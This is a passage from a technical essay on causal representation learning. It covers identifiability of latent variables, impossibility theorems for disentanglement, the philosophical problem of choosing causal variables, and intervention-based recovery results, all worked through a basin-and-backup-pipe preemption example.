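for y₁ up to one half, with a matching formula for the rest. It then produces the same gauge readings, with the same frequencies, as the model with two flows.

If we take the gauges in the opposite order, the same two steps return the true flows. The percentile of x₂ is s₂ itself, and the percentile of x₁ among cases with the same x₂ is s₁. We cannot tell from the readings which order to use. We can also get further solutions by first applying any smooth invertible function to the readings. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, because any observed variable can count as a source if independence is the only test.

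In this example, linear ICA would have found the flows, since they are not Gaussian and the true mixing is linear. The total and the share became candidates only because we allowed decoders with square roots and products. Whether the sources are identifiable depends on which mixing functions we allow, and some restrictions weaker than linearity also help. For example, one can recover the sources under weak conditions if the mixing is linear and each sensor then distorts its own reading. Hyvärinen and Pajunen also show that two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and meets some further conditions.

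### Locatello's theorem on disentanglement

Machine learning researchers know the same problem from work on disentanglement, which aims for representations where a change in one underlying factor, such as an object's colour, changes only one latent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general without supervision. Let z be a list of two or more independent latents with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

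- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
- every component of f(z) depends on every component of z (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere).

Because f is invertible, a matching decoder can produce the same images from f(z) as the original decoder produces from z. A learning method that receives only the images therefore has no basis for choosing between z and f(z), and a representation disentangled with respect to one is entangled with respect to the other.

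The proof shows why non-Gaussian sources do not make the latents identifiable once the mixing can be nonlinear. It replaces each latent with its percentile, replaces that percentile with the corresponding standard Gaussian value, rotates the results, and then reverses the two replacements. Rotation does not change the joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians, so the new latents have the same distribution as the originals, whatever that distribution was. For example, two uniform latents with values 0.5 and 0.9 have Gaussian values 0 and 1.28. A 45-degree rotation like the one in the basin example gives 0.91 and −0.91, which convert back to 0.82 and 0.18. If the second latent were 0.5 instead of 0.9, both results would change to 0.5.

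The theorem covers only independent latents, whereas causal variables usually influence one another. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent latents. Allowing dependence cannot by itself make the problem easier, because the percentile construction turns dependent variables into independent ones. Suppose the true latents are height and weight, and height influences weight. A model whose latents are a person's height percentile and their weight percentile for that height fits the same data, but neither of its latents influences the other. Even when the variables are known, observations may not determine how they are related. Uhler and Zhang (2025) note in *Causal Structure and Representation Learning with Biomedical Applications* that if two variables are dependent, observational data alone do not show which one influences the other.

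### The 2018 experiment and later work

Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, then the leading approach to unsupervised disentanglement. A variational autoencoder learns to reconstruct its input from latents that training keeps close to a Gaussian distribution. They combined six training objectives with six regularisation strengths, seven image data sets and 50 random seeds. They knew the true factors behind each image, so they could score how well each model had separated them.

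On average, the choice of objective explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, and the objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. As a result, many runs with poor settings scored higher than some runs with good settings.

This matters more because the researchers found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar scores showed no clear relationship to disentanglement. Settings that had done well on one data set were also of little use on another, where they matched or beat a random choice 59% of the time with the same measure of disentanglement and 55% of the time with a different one.

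These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern small networks trained on single images with no time order. The theorem still stands, but many later researchers have moved to problems it does not cover. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) how nonlinear ICA becomes identifiable when the data form a suitable time series, or when one also observes a variable that changes the distribution of the sources. Moran and Aragam describe two general remedies, restricting the form of the model or collecting richer data from different environments.

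### Invariance across environments

Data from several environments do not automatically help identify the causal variables. One might hope to find them by looking for a representation that supports a predictor that keeps working across environments. This approach relies on a common idea in causal inference, that causal mechanisms stay the same when other things change. If so, a predictor that uses the target's direct causes should keep working when someone intervenes on those causes, while one that relies on coincidental correlations may fail.

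Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, show that this is not enough. In their setting, hidden variables Z produce the observations X = g(Z) and also a target Y, which the learner observes directly:

Y = f(Z) + noise.

The environments include interventions that set all the hidden variables to any values, and the learner has unlimited data. The learner chooses an encoder and a predictor to minimise the worst-case squared error in predicting Y across the environments. If Z were observed, the only solution would be the true mechanism f. When Z is hidden, the encoder and predictor together must recover Z from X and then apply f. This does not determine the encoder and predictor separately, because for any invertible function Ψ, an encoder that outputs Ψ(Z) and a predictor that applies Ψ⁻¹ and then f give the same predictions in every environment.

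Assuming that f is linear removes little of this freedom. Suppose the target in the basin example is the water level, which equals P + B plus noise. One network can encode the two pipe flows and add them, while another can encode the rotated latents and multiply the first by √2. The two networks make identical predictions in every environment, including one in which someone has plugged the backup pipe. The second network's prediction doesn't use the second rotated latent, so almost anything that keeps the encoding invertible could replace that latent. Bing and colleagues prove that with a single target, linearity constrains only one direction in the latent space.

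Interventions can still be useful. The images taken with the backup pipe plugged may show how the basin works, but an objective that scores only predictions of Y does not use that evidence. Invariance can also help when combined with other assumptions. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2025) uses it to bring together many of the field's positive results. Bing and colleagues point out that their impossibility result does not rule out learning a predictor that works in new environments, since such a predictor does not require the causal variables.

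### Why a preference for some solutions is not a guarantee

The theorems of Hyvärinen and Pajunen and of Locatello and colleagues assume that the mixing function is essentially unrestricted and that the data are independent draws from one distribution, with no labels, time order or record of actions. A world model trained on recordings of actions and their results can also learn from the actions and their time order, so the theorems don't directly apply to it. They apply to an encoder trained on the same frames with the order shuffled and the actions discarded.

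The theorems show that the data do not favour the right variables, but the architecture and the training procedure might, so a trained network may still find them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point about the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, noting that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. This is plausible for the tank with two pipes. A decoder for the flows only has to add them, while a decoder for the total and the share needs a square root and a change of formula at 1 litre. A network biased towards simple functions would probably learn the flows.

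But as in the basin example, different mechanisms can produce the same readings. In a second tank, a pump could set the total flow and a diverter could set the share. Their settings are independent and determine the flows by the formulas for y₁ and y₂. A network that learns the flows from these readings has the right variables for the first tank but the wrong ones for the second, however strongly it is biased toward simple decoders.

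Relying on the preference therefore means assuming that the world is more like the first tank. This assumption may be reasonable, but it needs support from something other than the gauge readings. Locatello and colleagues likewise argue that a method's inductive biases must match the data set as well as select a particular solution.

The preference may also be too weak to rely on, as the effect of random seeds in the 2018 experiment suggests. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti note that many deep learning models assume Gaussian latents. In these models, as in LeWorldModel, any preference for one rotation over another must come from the network or the optimiser.

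Training several networks with different seeds and comparing their latents shows how consistent a preference is. If the latents disagree, a verdict that depends on a single network's latents is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because on the second tank every network might learn the flows and all be wrong.

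## Whether there is one correct set of causal variables

Identifiability theorems usually assume that the world has true variables z, which the mixing function turns into observations, and then prove how closely a learner can recover them. If the same world had two equally good sets of causal variables, such a theorem would only show how to recover the set someone had chosen to call z. Researchers disagree about whether this can happen. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, assumes that some sets of variables are better than others for causal analysis and defends several criteria for choosing among them. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, conclude that there is no unique causal representation.

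### Two descriptions of the same particles

Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes two particles on a line. Their positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent standard Gaussians, and each particle stays where it is unless something moves it:

P₁(t) := P₁(t − 1), P₂(t) := P₂(t − 1).

Now define two new variables:

C = 2P₁ + P₂, D = P₁ + 2P₂.

C and D contain the same information as P₁ and P₂, because P₁ = (2C − D)/3 and P₂ = (2D − C)/3. Their laws are just as simple, since C and D stay the same unless something changes them. But an action that changes only one variable in either description changes both variables in the other.

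| | P₁ | P₂ | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| After setting P₁ to 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Before | −1/3 | 5/3 | 1 | 3 |
| After setting C to 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Moving the first particle changes both C and D. Changing C alone moves both particles. (For the second case Spirtes prints starting positions of −5/3 and 13/3, which is an arithmetic slip.)

Spirtes considers only general causal laws, not actual causation, but his example also produces conflicting verdicts about actual causation. Suppose an agent puts the first particle at 2 when it could have put it at 0, and a buzzer sounds whenever the second particle is at 2 or beyond. The buzzer sounds because the second particle is at 3. If the variables are the positions, the agent's choice did not cause the buzzer to sound. If the variables are C and D, Halpern's definition lets us hold C at its actual value of 7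 while the agent makes the other choice. D then falls to 6, which implies that the second particle is at 5/3, so the buzzer would not sound. On this choice of variables, the agent's choice caused the buzzer to sound, even though the buzzer responds only to the second particle.

Nobody would accept that verdict, but it is harder to say what is wrong with C and D without assuming that positions are the right variables.

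### Independence and simplicity

Most methods for inferring causes from data assume that two variables are independent if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. One might object that C and D, unlike the positions, violate this assumption. They have a correlation of 0.8, although neither influences the other, and the positions are not a hidden common cause, since C and D are just another way of describing the positions.

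This objection rules out C and D but does not single out the positions. The positions are Gaussian, so rotating them gives other independent pairs, as in the basin example. Spirtes adds that in a linear system without Gaussian variables, one can always find a set that passes the test. He concludes that passing then results from how one constructed the variables, and that the empirical question is whether a real action manipulates one of them.

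Simplicity can help when one variable influences another. Suppose Q influences R:

Q = e₁, R = 3Q + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent disturbances. If we form C = 2Q + R and D = Q + 2R, the equations become

C = D − (2e₁ + e₂), D = (4/3)C + (e₁ + 2e₂)/3.

The single arrow from Q to R becomes a feedback loop between C and D, with correlated disturbances. Anyone who prefers simpler causal systems will choose Q and R.

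Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general, and finds that the two descriptions are indistinguishable in much less artificial cases than the particles. The algebra is short. If x = Bx + e describes a system and T is any invertible matrix, then y = Tx satisfies

y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te.

The matrices B and TBT⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues, so if one description settles into equilibrium, the other does too. Eberhardt's title refers to Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before some date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Grue seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define green.

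Eberhardt considers two ways to choose between sets of variables: preferring simpler causal systems, and asking whether we can intervene on the variables. We can't use simplicity to choose between the two descriptions of the particles, because their laws are equally simple. Even when one system is simpler, we still need a reason to think that it is the real one.

Faithfulness, the standard assumption that variables are independent only when the causal graph implies it, has a similar role in causal inference. Under this assumption, if two variables are independent, we should infer that no causal path connects them, rather than that two paths cancel out. This is usually sensible because exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but people sometimes build systems to cancel disturbances.

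### What counts as an intervention

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that an experiment can decide between causal descriptions only if we have already agreed which actions count as setting one variable. In such an experiment, we would set one variable, see what happens to the others, and reject any description that predicted something else.

They illustrate the problem with a conversation between two researchers, Omar and Sofia, about two correlated quantities, here called F and G. Sofia is sure that F causes G, so she predicts that if Omar sets G to 5, the distribution of F will not change. Omar does something that makes G equal 5, but F is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on F as well, and asks him to try again. He eventually finds an action that makes G equal 5 and leaves F's distribution alone. She takes this as confirmation, but she would have rejected any action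 that changed F's distribution, so her prediction could not have failed, even if G causes F.

It is difficult to avoid this circularity. Jørgensen and colleagues consider rules for deciding which real actions count as which interventions in a model, and list four requirements that seem reasonable:

1. If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
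2. An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
4. An action that creates dependencies which the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any rule that meets all four requirements is circular, at least for actions that have some effect on the variables. Under such a rule, every model that fits the observations passes every experimental test. To see why, suppose that an action counts as intervention d, but its results differ from those the model predicts for d. By requirement 4, the results are compatible with the graph, so the model can reproduce them with some other intervention b, which changes the mechanisms of as many variables as necessary. By requirement 1, the action counts as b. Requirement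 3 ensures that it still counts as d when we consider b as well. But b and d have different predicted results, which contradicts requirement 2.

To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one requirement. For example, we could treat every action as an intervention on a single variable, and reject the model if this assumption leads to a false prediction. This would rule out C and D if people could push only one particle at a time. But if every available action moved both particles in the proportions that change C and leave D unchanged, the same rule would rule out the positions.

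Identifiability does not remove this dependence on actions. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a learner can recover the assumed variables, up to order and rescaling, from experiments that each change one variable. They also show that the learner's model can still fail under their single-variable rule if a later action changes several variables at once. To rule this out, we would need an assumption about all the actions that might occur, including those outside the training data.

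### Ambiguous manipulations

The particle descriptions at least contain the same information. If a variable combines several others and we do not record the parts, it may be unclear what it means to set that variable. The usual example is total cholesterol, roughly the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. In a simplified model from Jørgensen and colleagues, LDL and HDL are independent standard Gaussians, and a heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL.

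| Change in total cholesterol | Average change in the heart disease score |
|---|---|
| A person whose total is 1 higher, in observational data | +0.5 |
| An action that raises LDL by 1 | +2 |
| An action that raises HDL by 1 | −1 |

Both actions raise total cholesterol by 1, but they have opposite effects. Randomising who receives a treatment does not solve the problem, because the result still depends on how the treatment raised the total. Spirtes notes that a randomised experiment would not reveal this ambiguity.

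Woodward and others require interventions to be well-defined. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong calls an intervention on X well-defined for studying Y if two conditions hold. First, X must have a sufficiently definite effect on Y under ideal interventions, which change Y only through X. Second, researchers must be able to work out that effect from the intervention they have. The ideal interventions only need to be conceivable. For example, Newton's laws imply what would happen to the tides if the moon were twice as far away, although nobody can move it. Dong therefore rejects the stricter view that only treatments, such as drugs or diets, can be causes and that attributes like mass cannot.

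The main difficulty with using this criterion to find the one correct set of variables is that its result depends on the effect we are studying. Interventions on total cholesterol may be ambiguous for heart disease but not for some other outcome. Dong accepts this and regards the choice of variables as a practical matter. He thinks we should ask whether to use X as a cause in a particular kind of study, rather than whether X is a cause.

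Data can sometimes reveal that a variable is ambiguous. In *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, Casini, Moneta and Capasso consider a case in which HDL causes one disease and LDL causes another. The two diseases are independent, but become dependent among people with the same total cholesterol. A standard search algorithm would wrongly infer that the diseases cause high cholesterol. Their method instead uses independent component analysis to separate the data into independent disturbances. Each disease has a disturbance of its own, but every disturbance that affects total cholesterol also affects one of the diseases. Under their assumptions, this shows that total cholesterol is a mixture of two causes. The method requires non-Gaussian disturbances, so it would not help with the rotated latents in the basin example.

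### Location and available actions

The most intuitive reason to prefer the particles' positions as variables is that each belongs to one place. Changing C without changing D requires moving both particles at the same moment by matching amounts. Spirtes points out that if the particles are far apart, no mechanism could do this reliably in response to their positions, because it would have to send a signal faster than light.

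He gives two reasons why location does not settle the question in general. First, predictions about a manipulation still apply if it happens by accident, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could produce it reliably, and we often do not know which variable an action changes. One drug might lower LDL, while another might lower total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL unchanged. Second, many variables have no separate locations. Inflation and gross domestic product are both properties of a whole economy, and psychological traits are properties of the same person.

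Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, start from actions instead. They choose a set of elementary actions and define causal relations in terms of it. X causes Y if every elementary action does one of two things:

- it changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y, or
- it leaves X alone but changes the relation between X and Y.

Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls. The elementary actions are swapping a ball of one colour for a ball of the other, and adding or removing a red ball. A swap changes both counts but preserves their sum, so the red count still equals the same total minus the blue count. Adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the blue count. By the definition, the blue count causes the red count. If we could add or remove blue balls instead of red ones, the red count would cause the blue count. The swaps are the same in both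 cases, so whether a swap is an intervention on the red count or the blue count depends on what else we can do.

The causal direction can also change with circumstances. If there is plenty of food in a rabbit hutch, adding a rabbit raises the total eaten but not the amount each rabbit eats. If food is short, adding one lowers the amount each rabbit eats but not the total. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude from this and their other elementary actions that consumption per rabbit causes total consumption when food is plentiful, and that total consumption causes consumption per rabbit when it is scarce.

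This approach makes the dependence on actions explicit and gives definite answers once we have chosen the actions. But we need a reason to call some actions elementary, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this question lies outside their framework. They also consider looking inside the system to see what each control does, but doubt that tracing the connection from a control to a variable is any easier than tracing the connections between variables.

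### Independent mechanisms and sparse change

Machine learning researchers often look for variables whose mechanisms can change separately. *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, by Bernhard Schölkopf and co-authors, proposes that a change in circumstances usually alters only a few of the mechanisms in a causal model (the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis). If so, we can look for variables for which most observed changes alter only a few mechanisms.

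Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate the idea with a child who places a ball on a sloping track, where sensors measure its speed at the bottom. An older child may start the ball higher, but this does not change the relation between starting position and speed. Moving the sensors changes that relation but not where the child starts the ball. Changing the distribution of speeds while keeping the same distribution of starting positions for each speed would be much harder, because we would have to change both the child's behaviour and the sensors and match the two changes carefully. This suggests that starting position causes speed.

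The idea is less convincing when one action necessarily affects several variables. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe an urn with many colours in a fixed order, where people can swap balls only between neighbouring colours, and add or remove balls only of the first colour. Their definition yields a causal graph over the counts. If people add and remove balls of the last colour instead, every arrow in the graph reverses, including arrows between colours far from either end. This reversal is hard to reconcile with the view that each variable has its own independent mechanism, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe it as a limitation of the idea.

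### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell propose a criterion that does not mention interventions. They look for latents that different agents would share even if they had learned different models of the same data. They call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. For an observation with two parts, X₁ and X₂, these are:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent.
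- **Redundancy.** One can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is a rough example. We can measure it in either half of a container, and once we know it, the details of one half tell us almost nothing more about the other.

Such a latent is stable across agents who agree about the distribution of the observations. Suppose one agent's latent Λ satisfies redundancy, so that Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂), and another agent's latent M satisfies mediation. Then f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent given M. Since both equal Λ, Λ is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M determines Λ. If both latents are natural, the same argument applies in reverse, so each is a function of the other.

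This guarantees that the agents can translate between their latents, but not that they divide those latents into the same variables. If the pair (P₁, P₂) is natural, then so is (C, D), because each pair determines the other. The criterion also depends on how we divide the observation into parts, and many divisions have no natural latent except a constant.

### The criteria applied to the basin

In the basin example, if there is a backup pipe behind the wall, the agent caused the overflow, and the pipe flows P and B give that verdict. If there is a diverter, the agent did not cause the overflow, and the rotated latents L₁ and L₂, which are proportional to the total flow and the difference between the flows, give that verdict. No published work applies these criteria to such a case, so the results below are derived from the criteria.

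| Criterion | Variables it selects | If there is a backup | If there is a diverter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest arrows, or faithfulness | Rotated latents | Wrong | Right |
| Sparse change when the valve moves | Rotated latents | Wrong | Right |
| Separate locations of the gauges | Pipe flows | Right | Wrong |
| Well-defined effects on the overflow | Either | Undecided | Undecided |
| Natural latents, if every image shows both gauges | Either | Undecided | Undecided |
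| Elementary actions, if we know them | Depends on the basin | Right | Right |

With the pipe flows as variables, the causal graph needs four arrows, because the valve affects both flows and both flows affect the overflow. With the rotated latents, it needs only two, one from the valve to L₂ and one from L₁ to the overflow. Faithfulness also favors the rotated latents. The chance of an overflow is the same whether the valve is open or shut. The pipe model explains this by two paths that cancel out, while the rotated model has no path from the valve to the overflow.

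If there is a backup, that cancellation isn't a coincidence, because a backup is meant to make up for the loss of the main pipe. The more reliable the backup is, the less the agent's action changes the probability of the outcome, and the more a preference for simple or faithful models counts against including the backup.

More generally, a learner that looks for sparse change, meaning latents of which the agent's action changes only one, will tend to miss the cases of preemption that Halpern's definition was designed to handle. Opening the valve changes the distributions of both P and B, but of only one rotated latent. This doesn't require an exact balance. If the backup supplied 0.9 litres instead of 1, a rotation of about 48 degrees would still confine the valve's effect to one latent. When an action changes only one latent, holding latents fixed can only cancel its whole effect or leave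 it unchanged. Halpern's definition then reduces to the but-for test, and the agent is never a cause in a case of preemption.

Location is a reason to choose the pipe flows, because each gauge is on a separate pipe. But if we could see behind the wall, we might find that the controls for the total and the diverter were in separate places, which would be a reason to choose those instead. Requiring variables to have well-defined effects does not help us choose. Total cholesterol fails that requirement, but total flow meets it, because another litre has the same effect on the basin whichever pipe it comes through. If two cameras each film both gauges, the pair of flows is a natural latent, but so is the rotated pair. If we instead treat the two gauges as the two parts of the observation, and the disturbances are small, the natural latent is approximately the valve's position, which both models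 already include.

Only the elementary actions give the right verdict for both basins. If someone can plug either pipe separately, the variables to use are P and B. If someone can adjust the reservoir's release and the diverter independently, the variables to use are the total and the difference. A designer or a plumber might know which of these is possible, but the recordings do not show it, so the list of possible actions has to be one of the assumptions behind the verdict.

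## What interventions on hidden variables recover

Someone who plugged the backup pipe and watched the basin would learn what is behind the wall. Causal representation learning uses the same idea on a larger scale. The learner receives recordings from several environments, which differ because something has changed one or more hidden mechanisms. The camera, and so the mixing function, is the same in all of them. The learner usually does not know which mechanisms changed.

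The table shows average flows in the basin, in litres, with and without the plug.

| Conditions | P | B | P + B | P − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, backup working | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve shut, backup working | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Valve open, backup plugged | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve shut, backup plugged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plug changes only one of the rules for the pipe flows, since the average of B goes from 1 − A to 0 while the average of P is still A. It changes both rules for the rotated latents, because the average total goes from 1 to A and the average difference goes from 2A − 1 to A. A learner that assumes each environment changes only one mechanism will therefore reject the rotated latents. If there is a diverter behind the wall, a change in the reservoir's release changes the rules for both pipe flows but only one rule for the rotated latents, the rule for the total,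 so the same assumption selects the rotated latents. The assumption gives the right variables for either basin as long as each environment does change only one mechanism.

The theorems differ mainly in how drastic the interventions must be. A perfect, or hard, intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with one that does not depend on the variable's causes, though the variable may still vary at random. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes but doesn't have to remove that dependence. Plugging the backup pipe is a perfect intervention, and fitting it with a weaker pump is a soft one.

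### Perfect interventions in linear models

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) studied latent variables that influence one another linearly and are observed through a linear mixture. They proved that data collected without intervention, plus data from one perfect intervention on each latent, determine the latents up to order and scale, even if all the noise is Gaussian. If even one latent has no intervention, this recovery can fail.

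Their two-variable example has the same form as a basin whose backup responds to the flow in the main pipe. Measure both flows from their averages, so that

B = −P + N,

where P and N are independent with variance 1. Two sensors read X₁ = 2P − 2B and X₂ = 2B − P. In a second environment, the variance of P falls to ¼ and nobody touches the backup. Now replace B with the total flow, T = P + B. The sensor readings become

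X₁ = 4P − 2T, X₂ = 2T − 3P.

T equals N, so it is independent of P in both environments. The model with P and T therefore fits all the recordings just as well as the model with P and B, although P influences B but not T.

The second environment does reveal P. If we subtract the inverse covariance matrix of the readings in one environment from that in the other, every entry of the result is 3. The result therefore has rank 1 and determines a single combination of the readings, X₁ + X₂, which equals P. Squires and colleagues show that the difference has rank 1 when the changed latent has no causes among the other latents and rank 2 otherwise. Their algorithm uses this to find the latents without causes first and then work down the graph. We also need an environment with the backup plugged to recover B. The plug makes B independent of P, but it makes T depend on P, so it cannot be a perfect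 intervention on T.

In simulations with five latents and ten observed variables, the errors shrank as the sample size rose from 2,500 to 250,000. Squires and colleagues used one million to 100 million simulated samples in a test based on measurements of lung cancer cells, where the effects were weaker. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the guarantee to systems with more latents than observed variables. One perfect intervention per latent is still enough in such systems, but only if the noise is non-Gaussian, because covariances no longer contain enough information.

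### Perfect interventions in nonlinear models

For nonlinear systems, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that two different perfect interventions on each latent are enough for component-wise recovery. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function, and the latents can influence one another in any way that has no loops. The order of the latents and an invertible rescaling of each one remain unknown, but neither ever changes a verdict under Halpern's definition.

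The proof compares how often the same image appears in two environments. Suppose that they differ only in a perfect intervention on one latent, vᵢ. The mixing function and the other mechanisms affect both frequencies equally, so they cancel:

p₁(x)/p₂(x) = m₁(vᵢ)/m₂(vᵢ),

where m₁ and m₂ are the distributions that the two interventions give to vᵢ. For example, suppose that two regulators each make the backup's flow ignore the main pipe. Under both, the flow has a standard deviation of 1 litre, but it averages 1 litre under one regulator and 0 under the other. The ratio is then exp(B − ½). Images that show a backup flow of 1 litre are 1.65 times as common under the stronger regulator, and images that show no backup flow are 0.61 times as common. One can therefore read B off the frequencies of the images, however complicated the images are.

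The ratio must always rise or always fall as vᵢ increases, or different values would give the same ratio. The learner must also know how many latents there are and which environments form a pair. Knowing the pairs is a strong assumption. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, up to the order of the latents.

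With only two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues need just one perfect intervention on each, plus ordinary recordings. Suppose V₁ causes V₂. The difficulty is that the learner does not know which environment changed the cause, so it might fit a model with the roles exchanged. Let

R = m₂(v₂)/p(v₂ | v₁)

be the ratio between V₂'s distribution under the intervention and its ordinary distribution given V₁. In the model with exchanged roles, R depends only on the supposed cause. That model also attributes the real change in V₁ to the supposed effect, which implies that the distribution of R stays the same when V₁ changes. The theorem rules this out with a genericity condition, which requires some continuous function φ for which

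E₀[φ(R)] ≠ E₁[φ(R)],

where E₀ is an average over the ordinary recordings and E₁ an average over those in which V₁'s mechanism changed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues argue that this should hold unless someone has tuned the mechanisms to each other. They also trained models on 50 simulated two-variable systems. In most cases the model with the correct graph and targets fitted new data best, and only such models approximately recovered the latents.

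If all we want is the causal graph, we can assume less about the mechanisms. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, use one perfect intervention on each latent and look only at which observed variables are independent of one another in each environment. Without knowing the number of latents, they recover the graph except for the direction of isolated edges, in which the cause has no causes of its own and the effect has no other cause. If P and B become independent after an unknown intervention, it could be that P causes B and the intervention was on B, or that B causes P and the intervention was on P.

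The method requires different latents to affect different parts of the observations. It would fail if every pixel depended on every latent, because no two pixels would ever be independent. It also recovers only the graph, not the latents themselves, so there are no latent variables to hold fixed when applying AC2. The graph can rule out an action as a cause if no path leads from it to the outcome, but it cannot show that an action was a cause.

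### Soft interventions and surrounding parents

Perfect interventions on hidden variables are difficult to perform. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) point out that it is unclear how to change exactly one variable before the variables are known, and that it may be impossible to cut a variable off from its causes. They allow all mechanisms to change at once in every environment, provided the causal graph and the mixing function stay the same.

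For linear models with d latents, the paper proves that d such environments are enough if the causal weights vary sufficiently between them. The proof also requires that at most one noise term is Gaussian and that no two have the same distribution. Changing many mechanisms at once helps, because the number of soft interventions needed can grow with the square of d when each one targets a single variable. In simulations with five, eight and ten latents, the paper's algorithm recovered the whole graph about 80% of the time.

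The theorem guarantees the graph but not the individual latents. Each learned latent may be a mixture of a true latent and its surrounding parents. A variable i is a surrounding parent of j if

- i is a direct cause of j, and
- i is also a direct cause of everything that j directly causes.

In a chain where V₁ causes V₂ and V₂ causes V₃, the only surrounding parent is V₂, the parent of V₃. A model can replace V₃ with V₂ + V₃ without changing the graph or the fit, but it cannot replace V₂ with a mixture of V₁ and V₂, because V₃ depends directly only on V₂ and no single mixture reproduces that dependence in every environment. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that mixing with surrounding parents is unavoidable without perfect interventions, even if each soft intervention changes only one variable.

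Ng and colleagues obtain the same result for any smooth invertible mixing function when the latents have nonlinear equations with additive Gaussian noise. Each environment may change several mechanisms, and the learner does not need to know which. But the method requires many environments, at least eight for two connected latents. Their result does not apply if the equations are linear in every environment, and the linear theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis allows at most one Gaussian noise term. So neither result on general environments covers the basin as described, which has linear equations and Gaussian disturbances.

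### A backup mixed with the main pipe

In preemption, the cause is usually a surrounding parent of the backup. The cause keeps the backup from acting, and either can produce the outcome, so the cause directly affects both the backup and what the backup affects. In the rock-throwing example, whether Suzy's rock hits is a surrounding parent of whether Billy's does. The verdict on the basin below is derived from the definitions, not taken from published work.

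Suppose that the backup senses the flow in the main pipe instead of the position of the valve:

P := A + N₁
B := 1 − P + N₂
Y = 1 (the basin overflows) if P + B ≥ 0.5.

As before, both disturbances were zero and the agent opened the valve, so P = 1 and B = 0. Opening the valve is again a cause of the overflow, because B can be held at 0. Now replace B with

B′ = B + 0.6P.

The equations become

B′ = 1 − 0.4P + N₂
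Y = 1 if 0.4P + B′ ≥ 0.5.

The graph is the same, since P still affects B′, and P and B′ still affect the overflow. Soft interventions do not distinguish the two models either. If someone installs a weaker pump, so that B = 0.7(1 − P) + N₂, then B′ = 0.7 − 0.1P + N₂. This changes one mechanism in each model, and P still affects the altered variable.

But with these latents, the verdict is now that the agent did not cause the overflow. The actual value of B′ is 0.6. If we shut the valve and hold B′ at 0.6, the total flow is 0.6 litres and the basin overflows. It also overflows if we hold P fixed instead, or hold nothing fixed. The verdict changes because holding B′ at 0.6 while the main pipe is dry implies that the backup supplies 0.6 litres, so we never consider the case in which the backup fails.

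The same calculation works for any mixture B + cP. Shutting the valve while holding the mixture at its actual value gives a total flow of c litres.

| c | Total flow, valve shut and mixture held | Did opening the valve cause the overflow? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| 2 | 2 | No |

Recovering the graph excludes c = 1, because B + P does not depend on P, but it excludes no other value in this example. The 2005 version of the definition also allows the mixture to be held at values it did not take. Under that version, opening the valve is a cause when c is below 1 but not when c is above 1. The verdict is indeterminate under both versions.

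If P is the candidate cause, the answer also depends on which alternative values of P we allow. If P could only have been 0 or 1, the table stays the same. If P could have been well below zero, it would be a cause even with c = 0.6, because a strong backward flow in the main pipe would drain the basin.

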